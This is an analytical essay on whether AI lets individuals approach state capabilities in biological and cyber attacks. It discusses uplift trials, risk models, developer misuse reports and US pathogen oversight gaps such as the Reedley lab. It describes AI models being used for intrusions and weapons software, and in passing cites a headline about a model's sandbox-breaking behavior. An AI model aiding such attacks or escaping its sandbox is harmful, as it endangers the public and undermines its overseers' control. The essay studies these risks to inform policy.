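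Hanson also worries that "bad cases make bad law", meaning that rules designed for extreme and unlikely situations tend to work badly. Stronger governance has its own extreme dangers, such as a world government that becomes a tyranny nobody can remove. Bostrom admits that he says almost nothing about these downsides. This is a serious gap in an argument for more policing, since the dangers of misuse and of stronger governance are both speculative and no one knows which is larger.

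In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) takes the idea more seriously but questions what kind of claim it is. It concerns all possible future technologies, so nobody can test it in the usual way. Nielsen proposes a rough opposite, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that any technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even without stronger governance. He thinks many people assume this without arguing for it. He also warns against trusting intuition, citing Admiral William Leahy, an experienced weapons expert who said the atomic bomb would never go off.

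Nielsen's more useful criticism is that how dangerous a technology is depends on the conditions around it. Fire does less harm in a town with fire engines and fire-resistant buildings, and whether a germ causes a pandemic depends on people's immunity. Bostrom partly allows for this by saying that a vulnerability can close once protection becomes affordable. But his main image, of inventors drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black one, suggests that each invention is either safe or fatal from the start. If Nielsen is right, governments can change how dangerous an invention is by deciding which defences to develop first.

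### A few likely attackers or many unlikely ones

The number of capable people matters because the chance of an attack rises with it. If each of *n* actors has a chance *p* of attacking in a given year, and they decide independently, the chance of at least one attack that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Capable actors | Yearly chance that each attacks | Yearly chance of at least one attack |
|---|---|---|
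| 10 states | 1% | 9.6% |
| 10,000 individuals | 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 individuals | 1 in 100,000 | 63% |

In the table, ten states and 10,000 individuals produce almost the same yearly risk, about 10%, even though each state is a thousand times likelier to attack than each individual. But the number of individuals could grow tenfold if a technique became cheaper or easier, whereas the number of states is nearly fixed. States are also easier to influence one by one. If five of the ten gave up the weapon, as South Africa gave up its bombs, the risk from states would fall to about 5%. If the number of individuals grew to 100,000, each would have to become about ten times less likely to attack to bring their combined risk back to 10%, and most of them would be unknown to any government.

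The calculation covers the chance of an attack but not its size. Suppose a state's attack would kill 100,000 people and an individual's would kill 100. Average deaths per year would then be about 10,000 in the first row, ten in the second, and only 100 even in the third. Individuals become the larger danger only if the technology also lets each of them do harm on roughly a state's scale. The calculation also assumes that actors decide independently, which is doubtful for states, because a war could lead several of them to attack in the same year.

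Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the risk of a lone attacker or very small group causing an epidemic. His central estimates are that about 89,000 people could engineer a virus and that the chance of such an epidemic is 0.15% a year. These figures imply that roughly one capable person in 12 million would try in a given year, far below the rate in the table. But Righetti also estimates that a successful epidemic would kill around 2.5 million people, so even a small probability matters.

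Righetti then supposed that AI systems could teach laboratory skills and help plan an attack, with no new safeguards. In his model, the number of capable people rose about elevenfold, to 981,000, and the yearly risk rose about sevenfold, to 1.0%. The risk grew less because he assumed most of the newcomers would be less likely than trained biologists to attempt an attack. Six experts and five experienced forecasters who reviewed the model gave somewhat lower median estimates, 0.1% rising to 0.6%. The ranges are very wide. The least certain input is how many people would try, because such attacks have been so rare.

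### The chain of steps before an attack

Sandberg and Nelson (2020) studied the same trade-off in *Who Should We Fear More*. In their model, an actor has to pass a series of independent steps between intending an attack and carrying it out. The chance of passing each step rises with the actor's power, slowly at first, then steeply, before levelling off. Power is distributed among actors according to a power law, so weak actors are very common and strong ones are very rare.

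As a simplified example of how the number of steps affects the result, suppose ten weak actors and one strong actor all try. Each weak actor has a 50% chance of passing any step, and the strong actor has a 90% chance.

| Number of steps | Expected successes among the ten weak actors | Expected successes for the strong actor | Weak actors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.16 | 0.53 | 23% |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 49% |
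| 2 | 2.5 | 0.81 | 76% |

Suppose an attack takes six steps, and ten weak actors each have a 50 percent chance of completing any one step. Each weak actor then succeeds one time in 64, while a single strong actor succeeds more than half the time and is the more likely source of an attack. If the attack takes only two steps, each weak actor succeeds one time in four, and the ten together produce about three times as many successes as the strong one. Sandberg and Nelson found this pattern in their fuller model, in which low-powered actors can quickly overtake powerful ones as the number of steps falls.

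Making steps easier can have much the same effect as removing them. If all six steps remained but each weak actor's chance at every step rose from 50% to 75%, the ten weak actors would have 1.8 expected successes in total, more than the strong actor could achieve even if it never failed. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), a paper about an AI model for designing proteins, uses this reasoning to argue that a tool can add to the danger without solving the whole problem for an attacker.

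The model is less convincing on intent, its first step. Power helps with money, skill and equipment, but it doesn't make a government more willing to start an epidemic that might reach its own people. If most strong actors stop at this step, the model overstates their share of the risk.

### One step that may matter more than the rest

The model gives a different answer if the steps are unequal. *Who Should We Fear More* finds that the hardest step is then the main limit on what actors can do. Suppose a weak actor passes an ordinary step half the time and a very hard step one time in 1,000, while a strong actor passes the ordinary step 90% of the time and the hard one half the time. Ten weak actors then have 0.005 expected successes in total and the strong actor has 0.45, so it would take 900 weak actors to match the strong one.

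Montague, of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, argues in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* (2023) that an attacker who designs a new organism to cause a catastrophe has to find out whether it will spread in the real world. Montague thinks spread depends at least 99% on the surroundings, including people's bodies and behaviour, so nobody can calculate it from the organism's design. Laboratories are designed to shut out those influences. Any change to the organism could change how it spreads, so the work would have to start again after each redesign.

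Montague estimates that this step is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier ones. If so, only an actor with large resources and a deliberate plan could cause a catastrophe with a new organism. He also thinks that states mostly avoid biological weapons because they have easier ways to wage war. He therefore considers medium-sized ideological organisations the most likely attackers, since they could pay for the work but are small enough to avoid notice. He concludes that governments should spend less effort restricting access to biological tools and more on intelligence that could detect a large testing programme.

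The argument is plausible, but the estimate of difficulty is not a measurement and applies only to new organisms. Montague thinks a known disease would do less harm because doctors would recognise it and might already have vaccines, but this depends on health authorities responding quickly and well. Under Righetti's estimate, by contrast, a lone attacker could start a deadly epidemic without discovering a new virus.

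Sandberg and Nelson accepted that a single, much harder step might overturn their conclusion, so the disagreement is mostly about biology. Trials in which novices attempt ordinary laboratory tasks would not settle it, because Montague already agrees that the early steps have become easier. Records of past state programmes would be better evidence if they showed how much time and money each stage took. Researchers could also test how well they predict which natural variants of a virus will spread, using only what they knew beforehand. Consistent success would weaken Montague's claim that such prediction is impossible. Records of failed plots would also help if they showed the step at which each one failed.

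Aum's biological work provides little evidence either way, since the sect failed long before the step Montague has in mind. The most direct test, releasing a new organism to see whether it spreads, would be unethical. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the barriers to biological attacks are hard to identify, and that it is even harder to tell whether AI is lowering them.

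### Estimating the worst case

Millett and Snyder-Beattie tried to estimate the chance that a biological weapon would cause human extinction. No such event has happened, so they used three indirect methods and called the results initial guesses.

| Method | Estimated chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk | 2% by 2100, or about 1 in 4,600 a year |
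| Accidents and misuse in research on dangerous pathogens | Between 1 in 60 million and 1 in 1.25 million a year |
| Extrapolation from past terrorism | About 1 in 700,000 a year |
| Extrapolation from past wars | About 1 in 2 million a year |

The highest estimate is more than 10,000 times the lowest. The survey was informal, and the organisers had not tested whether the participants were good at judging probabilities. The 2% is the median answer for an engineered pandemic.

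The research estimate starts from a risk assessment that put the yearly chance of a pandemic from an American laboratory accident at 0.002% to 0.1%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse and quadrupled the result to include other countries. They then assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to extinction. They call this last figure "somewhat arbitrary", and the final estimate is proportional to it.

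The extrapolations assume that deaths follow a power law, so that each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack less likely by the same factor, about three for terrorism. Under this assumption, the chance that an attack kills more than *x* people is *x*^−0.5, or about 1 in 70,000 for five billion people. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed one attack a year and a 10% chance that so many deaths would eventually lead to extinction.

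The formula fits the historical record poorly. It implies that one attack in ten kills more than 100 people, so 35 years should have brought three or four such attacks. The deadliest in the data, the anthrax letters, killed five people. If the formula were right, a record that mild would happen only about one time in forty. One reason for the poor fit is that the formula treats every attack as if it killed someone, when most kill nobody. The method also extrapolates from attacks that killed a handful of people to one that would kill billions.

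Thorstad argues that Millett and Snyder-Beattie give little credible support even for these figures, which are far below some others. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, put the risk of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 by 2100. He argues that as biotechnology spreads, the people able to use it are more likely to include someone who wants to cause a catastrophe. Thorstad replies that this shows only that someone might want to cause one, not that the technology will make it possible. That is a fair criticism of the 1 in 30 figure, but it doesn't show that the risk is negligible, because nobody can yet have evidence about the biotechnology of the 2080s.

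Millett and Snyder-Beattie used their estimates to compare ways of spending money. They assumed that spending $250 billion on better health systems over a century would cut the risk of extinction by 1%. If the lives of all future generations are counted, each year of life saved would cost between 12 cents and $1,600. The result depends heavily on those future lives. If future benefits are discounted by 5% a year, the research and power-law estimates imply a cost of at least $190,000 per year of life, more than health systems in rich countries usually pay.

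Their figures also imply that terrorism is almost three times as likely as war to cause extinction. But if the exponent for terrorism were 0.6 instead of 0.5, the estimate for terrorism would fall about tenfold and war would be the larger danger.

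## Does AI bring individuals closer to what states can do?

AI has probably narrowed the gap most in computer security, where one person can now run attacks that until recently needed a team. In biology, novices with AI answer technical questions far better than novices without it, but trials show a much smaller effect on what they can do in a laboratory. Those trials used models from 2025, and the models of late 2026 are considerably stronger. States use AI too, and they have the laboratories and staff to act on what it produces.

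### How researchers measure uplift

Uplift is how much better people perform a task with a tool than with the resources they had before. To measure AI's uplift, researchers usually assign people at random to use either the internet alone or the internet plus AI, then compare the results. The internet is the right baseline because a model that only repeats what a search engine finds gives an attacker nothing new.

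Most tests of AI don't measure how well people perform with its help. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and researchers compare a model's score with that of human experts. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model scored higher than 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. This doesn't show that a beginner with o3 could do what a virologist does. The beginner would also have to know what to ask, notice when an answer is wrong and do the work by hand, none of which a benchmark measures.

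In early 2024 the research organisation RAND compared plans that people wrote with and without AI for a hypothetical biological attack, and found no significant difference. Hyperdimensional's *AI Biorisk*, a sceptical essay from that time, cited the study and argued that a model trained on the internet was unlikely to add much to what was already online. That was a reasonable argument for the models of the time. The essay also argued that anyone able to make a new weapon probably wouldn't need AI.

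### 153 novices in a laboratory

The largest public test of uplift in a real laboratory took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the research group Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks representing skills needed to make a virus. They received safety training but no instructions for the tasks.

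The study randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group of 77 could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. Neither this difference nor the difference on any individual task was statistically significant, though the AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was on a routine skill that the researchers had expected to depend heavily on tacit knowledge, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, against 55% of the others.

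After seeing these results, the researchers combined all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, so the interval includes anything from a moderate disadvantage to a large benefit. They estimated the probability of at least some benefit at about 86%.

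AI users also got further through the intermediate steps, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 that the researchers tracked. This could matter for someone with more than eight weeks, but it may mean only that the AI users got stuck later.

The participants' opinions fit these modest results. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show how to hold or move something. AI users lost some confidence in the models between the second and eighth weeks, while people without access became more confident that AI would have helped them. Heavy users did no better than light users on the one task where the researchers could check this.

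### What nine successes can show

Only nine people completed the core tasks, and two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and recruited enough people to detect that gap. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

The trial is much better evidence against a very large effect. Experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) had expected 27% of the AI group, or about 21 people, to finish. If that had been the true rate, the chance of four or fewer finishing would have been about one in a million.

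The result led several forecasters to lower their estimates of biological risk somewhat, according to METR. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that their estimates also moved closer together. The forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a later trial found a fivefold uplift. So they saw laboratory skill as an important barrier, but far from the only one.

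Small gains could still compound over a series of steps. If AI made success at each of three independent tasks 1.42 times as likely, success at all three would be almost three times as likely. The trial shows no sign of this. In the same statistical model, the estimated gain for the three core tasks together was only 1.32, although the interval was again wide, from 0.69 to 2.35.

The trial was easier than real life in some ways and harder in others. Active Site supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, and participants practised separate tasks without having to join them into one project, so the rate of about 6% overstates how many novices could do everything alone. But participants had only four hours of training in using AI, whereas a determined person could spend years on the work.

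A smaller test gave a more encouraging result for AI, but it is weak evidence. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done laboratory work. Three of the five with ChatGPT completed a common, harmless procedure on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped people who got stuck, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

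The pilot's observations are more useful than its numbers. While the team was designing the study, volunteers tried a version of ChatGPT that could handle video and sound, and its instructions kept mentioning a red button that the equipment didn't have. A later model without video did not have this problem, but its answers were so long that they slowed people down.

### Better answers on a screen

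The effect was much larger when novices worked entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by the AI data company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio. In the study, 57 participants with little or no experience of complex biology experiments worked through eight sets of difficult problems, some of which took up to 13 hours.

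Participants with AI were a little over 17% accurate, compared with about 5% for those with only the internet, a large gain of roughly three and a half times. The widely repeated figure of 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) is a ratio of odds, which exaggerates the difference in scores.

Novices with AI also scored higher than experts on three of the four problem sets for which expert scores existed. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question while the novices had ample time, so this comparison probably overstates how well the novices did relative to the experts. On most problem sets, the best AI model alone did better than the novices with AI, which suggests that the novices often failed to get the best answers out of the models or didn't trust them.

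AI gave no advantage on one problem set. Zhang and colleagues think this was because everyone had received the main scientific paper on the subject in advance. If so, much of AI's help on the other sets may have been in finding the right information and making sense of it.

Both studies used models from about the same time, so the difference in results comes mainly from the tasks. A novice can copy a model's answer into a computer-based test, but in a laboratory the novice has to carry it out, and one mistake can ruin days of work without any obvious sign. The models in the Active Site trial often gave wrong details for one of the tasks, and Hong and colleagues point out that beginners may lack the knowledge to spot such errors.

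The results also conflict less than the headline figures suggest. Measured as a ratio of success rates, the gain was about 3.5 in the computer study and about 1.4 in the laboratory trial. The ranges around these estimates overlap slightly, because the low end of the first, about 2.4, is just below the high end of the second. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that uplift "may be substantially greater" for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work.

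### What the models of 2026 change

No laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models seems to have been published. Four new leading models came out while Active Site was running its trial. Luca Righetti, one of its senior researchers, argues in the METR post that somebody should run a new trial about every six months. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, less than at least one leading biology benchmark, and he thinks finding skilled staff is a harder problem than funding.

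Tests of the models themselves show rapid improvement. According to *ABC-Bench* (2026), leading models match or exceed experts on tasks that combine biology with programming. One of OpenAI's 2025 models also wrote and ran a routine procedure on a laboratory robot. Robots could eventually make up for a novice's lack of manual skill, though the novice would first need access to one.

Anthropic has also become more worried about its own models. It says it tightened its safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make weapons. By September 2026, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help such a person make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new one,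 according to its pre-release assessment.

The first of these judgements goes beyond the findings of the 2025 trials. It may still be right, since the model is much newer, but Anthropic relies on different evidence, mainly tests of models and exercises in which people write plans. In one such exercise in April 2026, plans written with Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, against 6.6 with an earlier model, according to *Section 2*, a set of notes on Anthropic's results. That is a clear improvement, but a plan with four critical failures would presumably not work.

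Expert teams tested Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, according to Anthropic's account, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. None of the teams' reports scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. The model was good at searching the literature and at computation, but poor at judging which ideas were new or which details mattered. Mowshowitz agrees that it did not cross Anthropic's higher threshold, but complains that nobody outside the company knows what score would cross it.

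A developer's estimate of risk also depends on whether its safeguards are working. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary. It did so because it had discovered that, by mistake, its filters against biological weapons had not run on its contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls this the most serious disclosure in the document.

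### Attacks that need no laboratory

A computer attack is made of software, so an AI model can do much of the work itself. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. In November, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws in a test by Anthropic, which offers the model mainly to vetted organisations. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that an engineer at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, said it found roughly twice as much as the previous version. Defenders can use the same skill to repair flaws before attackers exploit them.

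Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attacks that the company's investigators disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. All of them involved models weaker than Mythos.

- In spring 2026 one French-speaking activist targeted 42 European parties, media organisations and other bodies, and got into at least 14 of them. The activist stole about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, including people's political opinions. Working alone, the activist also built a searchable database for exposing supporters of a political movement.
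- Criminals whom Anthropic links to the ShinyHunters group stole more than a terabyte of data from one technology company. In another case, an attacker took data belonging to about 200 customers of a single software supplier, and AI agents did nearly all the work.
- A group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government body.
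- Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, ran an espionage operation against about 50 organisations. Their AI agents kept looking for unknown software flaws while they were away.

Anthropic concludes that non-state actors now have capabilities that only states used to have, and that the main remaining difference is intent. In November 2025 it described a suspected state-sponsored group whose AI agents carried out attacks largely on their own. Within about ten months it had found criminals and a lone activist working in much the same way, so in this case a state seems to have been first, but by less than a year.

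These cases have no control group, so nobody knows what the activist could have done without AI. Anthropic's claim that such a campaign would have needed many skilled people is an expert judgement, not a measurement of how much AI helped. The company also chose its most striking cases and could see only what happened on its own service. It says that none of the attacks relied on an entirely new kind of technique, and that in several of the most serious ones a person directed every step.

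The claim about intent is also slightly overstated. The activist stole data from parties and media organisations, while the Russian group collected from ministries, embassies and arms manufacturers. A state can use what it steals because it has analysts who can read military documents and armed forces that can act on them. But the technical gap between individuals and states does seem to have become much smaller.

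This could also make states harder to deter. Investigators used to treat a sophisticated attack as a sign that a government was behind it, and Anthropic thinks this sign is no longer reliable. If a ministry can't tell whether a state or a skilled amateur attacked it, states have less reason to fear retaliation.

### Do states gain as much?

Anthropic's investigators found people with real expertise getting round the company's regional restrictions to use its AI, although sceptics in 2024 had doubted that such people would need it. The investigators reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 separate biological research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential. In about an hour, one reseller's customer used Claude to draft a complete grant application for research on a family of dangerous viruses.

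Anthropic does not accuse these scientists of intending harm, and its evidence that AI made them more capable is mixed. In one case, its filters restricted a bird flu researcher to its weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. The filters barely hindered some of the toxin research, because they are designed to detect known weapons and these projects also had plausible medical uses.

State programmes could gain a good deal from stronger models. Anthropic cites the US intelligence agencies' 2026 assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A state laboratory has experts who can recognise bad suggestions and the equipment to test good ones, so the same model may help it more than it helps a novice.

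Whether AI narrows the gap depends on how the gap is measured. Suppose each of 1,000 novices has a 1% chance of completing a difficult task and one state team has a 60% chance. If AI doubles everybody's odds, each novice's chance rises to about 2% and the state's to 75%. The state is now further ahead in percentage points, but the expected number of successful novices has risen from 10 to 20, while the state can succeed only once. Equal uplift can therefore increase the danger from individuals more than the danger from states, even though no individual has caught up.

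Biology may depend more on Montague's hardest step, finding out whether a new organism will spread. If so, AI that makes the early steps easier would bring individuals closer to making known weapons, but would mainly help states make new ones. The trials can't settle this, because they tested only early laboratory skills.

Weapons engineering lies somewhere between computer attacks and biology, since AI can write the software but not build the hardware. Anthropic found a small freelance team in Russia, which it thinks was not a state body, using Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones. The team had begun testing it on real electronics. Another group, in northern Yemen, most of which the Houthi movement controls, used several copies of Claude to write code, do research and review work on missile guidance. It already had expertise and hardware. The group test-fired a guided rocket,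 apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong.

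## Why is it hard to monitor scientists and small firms?

A government can keep track of nuclear material because there is little of it and making more takes a large plant. Overseers have much less to look at in biology and software. Biologists work in ordinary rooms with equipment that a hospital or brewery might own, and a programmer needs only a computer. Dangerous people are also hard to identify, since almost everyone in these fields is harmless and the few who aren't may look no different until they act.

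| | Nuclear weapons | Biology | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the work needs | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which come from large plants | Common laboratory equipment and living cultures | A computer |
| What an overseer can check | Plants, fuel and shipments | Registered laboratories and sales of listed organisms | Accounts with internet, cloud and AI companies |
| What a theft leaves missing | Metal that inspectors can weigh | Often nothing, because cultures regrow | Nothing, because a copy leaves the original in place |

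The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants, works partly like an auditor. Operators declare how much material they hold, and inspectors measure it, seal containers and leave cameras running. The system can miss undeclared plants, such as Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, which an exiled opposition group revealed in 2002. But a site like that takes years and many workers to build, so spies, satellites or defectors have many opportunities to expose it.

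Living organisms are hard to audit because they multiply. The Federal Select Agent Program, which oversees the most closely regulated organisms and toxins in the United States, reported nine losses and no thefts from laboratories in 2024. This is only weak evidence that no thefts occurred, because someone can take a trace of a culture and the flask will still look full the next day.

Software companies can see some of what their customers do, which is how Anthropic found the activist who targeted 42 European organisations. But they can't see what somebody does on a private machine with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Even a complete record can be ambiguous, because professional security testers write much the same code as criminals.

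### The laboratories on the list

The U.S. government closely monitors a small part of biology. It lists about 68 organisms and toxins, called "select agents", that it considers a severe threat, and any site that holds one must register with the Federal Select Agent Program. The site must report what it holds, where, why, and who will have access, and inspectors visit before work can start. At the end of 2024 the program covered 230 sites and 8,902 people. Universities made up 36% of the sites and commercial firms only 17%.

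Two incidents led to these rules. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a white supremacist in Ohio, ordered plague bacteria by post from a culture collection. Having them was not a crime, so prosecutors charged him with fraud. Congress responded in 1996 by regulating transfers of dangerous organisms, but laboratories that only kept them still didn't have to register. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress barred certain people from possessing select agents. Two laws in 2002 required registration for possession, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024). One of them also made the attorney general responsible for checking everyone who needs access, according to the CDC's Select Agent Program page.

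The FBI searches electronic records for disqualifying facts, such as a serious criminal conviction, and repeats the search every three years. In 2024 the program approved 4,210 people and refused 18, about one decision in 235. The most common reason for refusal was being in the country illegally, which applied to seven of the 18.

A records search can't show what somebody intends. The government kept approving Bruce Ivins's access for years after the 2001 anthrax attacks, which the FBI later blamed on him. In 2011 a panel of psychiatrists and other experts who had read his medical records concluded that his history should have disqualified him from a security clearance. Since 2012, sites with the most dangerous agents (119 of them in 2024) have also had to judge whether staff are suitable before giving them access, and to keep assessing them afterwards. These assessments rely on supervisors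 and colleagues, who know far more about a person than a database contains but may also be that person's friends.

The program conducted 196 inspections in 2024 and suspended or revoked no registrations, but it referred 14 matters to the FBI. It takes the small number of serious problems as a sign that most sites follow the rules. That is probably right, but sites that register voluntarily and expect inspections are the least likely to hide anything.

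### Everyone else

Most American biology falls outside the program. The Congressional Research Service found no general federal law on laboratory safety and security. The government attaches most of its other rules to grants, so an institution that breaks them risks its funding. A firm that takes no federal money generally doesn't have to follow them. Some of these rules also cover privately funded work. The National Institutes of Health, for example, applies its rules on genetic engineering to all such work at any institution it funds, whoever pays for the project.

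Nobody knows how many high-containment laboratories the United States has, because those without select agents do not have to register. The biosecurity expert Gerald Parker called the oversight system a "patchwork" that confuses even the institutions trying to comply, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Hearing Wrap Up High Risk Laboratories Need Updated Biosafety and Biosecurity Standards*.

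Select agents have been found at unregistered sites at least 100 times since 2003, according to *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting*. In 2014 workers clearing a government storage room in Maryland found vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s, and later tests showed that some of the virus was still alive. Smallpox is the most restricted virus, and only two laboratories in the world are supposed to hold it, yet these vials went unnoticed for decades, apparently because people forgot about them.

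The list leaves out many organisms that can hurt people, including HIV, salmonella and the bacteria that cause tuberculosis. In 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh used salmonella bought from an American laboratory to make more than 700 people ill in Oregon. Health officials at first blamed restaurant workers, and the truth emerged a year later when the sect's leaders fell out.

Amateurs are another gap in monitoring, though probably a smaller one. Hobbyists can practise simple genetic engineering at home or in shared community laboratories without a federal licence, if they avoid listed agents. A 2013 survey by the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, found that only 8% of amateur biologists worked solely at home, but people who work alone and in secret are the least likely to answer a survey. The FBI has responded partly by getting to know the community laboratories, whose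 members might notice a worrying newcomer before officials do.

### Reedley and Las Vegas

In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, who enforced the building code in Reedley, a California town of about 26,000 people, noticed a garden hose sticking out of a supposedly empty warehouse. Inside she found workers in white coats, thousands of vials and about 1,000 laboratory mice. Some labels named diseases such as HIV, while others were in Mandarin or in a code that officials never fully deciphered.

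Harper told the county and the FBI. According to *Investigation Into the Reedley Biolab*, a report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the FBI closed its inquiry about two months later because it believed there were no weapons of mass destruction on the site. Local officials returned with a warrant in March 2023. They say the CDC refused to take their call until their congressman intervened. The CDC then declined to test any of the vials, even though the town offered to pay. It reported no evidence of select agents, based mostly on reading labels. Officials later reported a refrigerator marked "Ebola".

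The warehouse belonged to the business of Jia Bei Zhu, a Chinese citizen wanted in Canada who was living under another name. His company had bought pathogens from respected American suppliers. The committee points out that anyone buying certain cold medicines in the United States must show photo identification, because criminals can make methamphetamine from them, but no such rule covers pathogens outside the select agent list.

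In 2022 a customer sued Zhu over faulty COVID-19 tests, and a court-ordered inspection of his Fresno premises found an unsanitary warehouse. Prosecutors allege that he moved to Reedley and renamed the company to escape scrutiny, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reedley biolab operator convicted* (2026).

In May 2026 a federal jury convicted Zhu of wire fraud, conspiracy, distributing substandard medical devices and lying to the Food and Drug Administration. He had sold more than a million tests for nearly $4 million, according to KTNV's *Man with ties to Las Vegas biolab found guilty*. None of the charges concerned the pathogens, and prosecutors used fraud law, as they had with Harris three decades earlier. The judge postponed his sentencing in August to allow a motion for a new trial, according to ABC30's *Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed* (2026). KMJ's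 *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026) reports another delay in October.

By then investigators had found a second site, a rented house in Las Vegas. Police and the FBI searched it at the end of January 2026 after a tip from someone who had worked there, and seized laboratory equipment and more than 1,000 samples. Property records linked the house to Zhu, who was already in jail. The FBI did not know of any biological training that the property manager, Ori Solomon, had received, according to KTNV's *Who is Ori Solomon?*. Prosecutors charged Solomon with illegally possessing guns but later dropped the federal case, leaving a state charge of improperly disposing of hazardous waste, according to KTNV's *Federal charges for property manager connected to Las Vegas illegal biolab dropped*. No court has found that the house was an illegal laboratory.

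Zhu's purpose in keeping the pathogens is still unclear. The committee found that, apart from the "Ebola" label, the named organisms did not fit a weapons programme, but they also had no obvious use in selling relabelled tests. It noted more than $1.3 million in unexplained payments from Chinese banks, which it thought might indicate money laundering. According to the Chinese-language World Journal's *非製造生化武器 加州恐怖實驗室中國負責人被定這罪*, the FBI later said that the pathogens could no longer be identified and posed no threat to the community. The most likely explanation may be that Zhu was a careless fraudster who kept stock from earlier ventures. But nobody tested the Reedley vials when they could have, so a more sinister purpose is hard to rule out.

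A cheated customer, a building inspector and a worker, all outside the regulatory system, exposed Zhu's operation on separate occasions. In February 2026 supporters of a bill written in response to Reedley asked House leaders for a hearing and warned of an "oversight gray zone" (*Letter Calling for an Hearing on H.R.5747* (2026)).

### He Jiankui

Universities and colleagues are supposed to notice what a regulator can't. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, twin girls. He Jiankui had altered a gene in their embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Most scientists thought gene editing was far too risky for embryos that would become children, especially since doctors already had safer ways to protect them from a father's infection.

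He had taken unpaid leave from the university, which said it knew nothing about the experiment. Chinese investigators concluded that he had raised his own money, forged ethical approval and evaded supervision. He also had other people take blood tests in place of the fathers, because Chinese rules barred people with HIV from fertility treatment. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

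Yet several scientists in the United States knew about his plans or the pregnancy months before the births, and at least one told him firmly not to go ahead. None of them stopped him or told the public. They may have thought that he had permission or that the matter was confidential. No one had the job of receiving such reports, and it was unclear which authority a worried foreigner should have contacted.

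### Britain and Denmark

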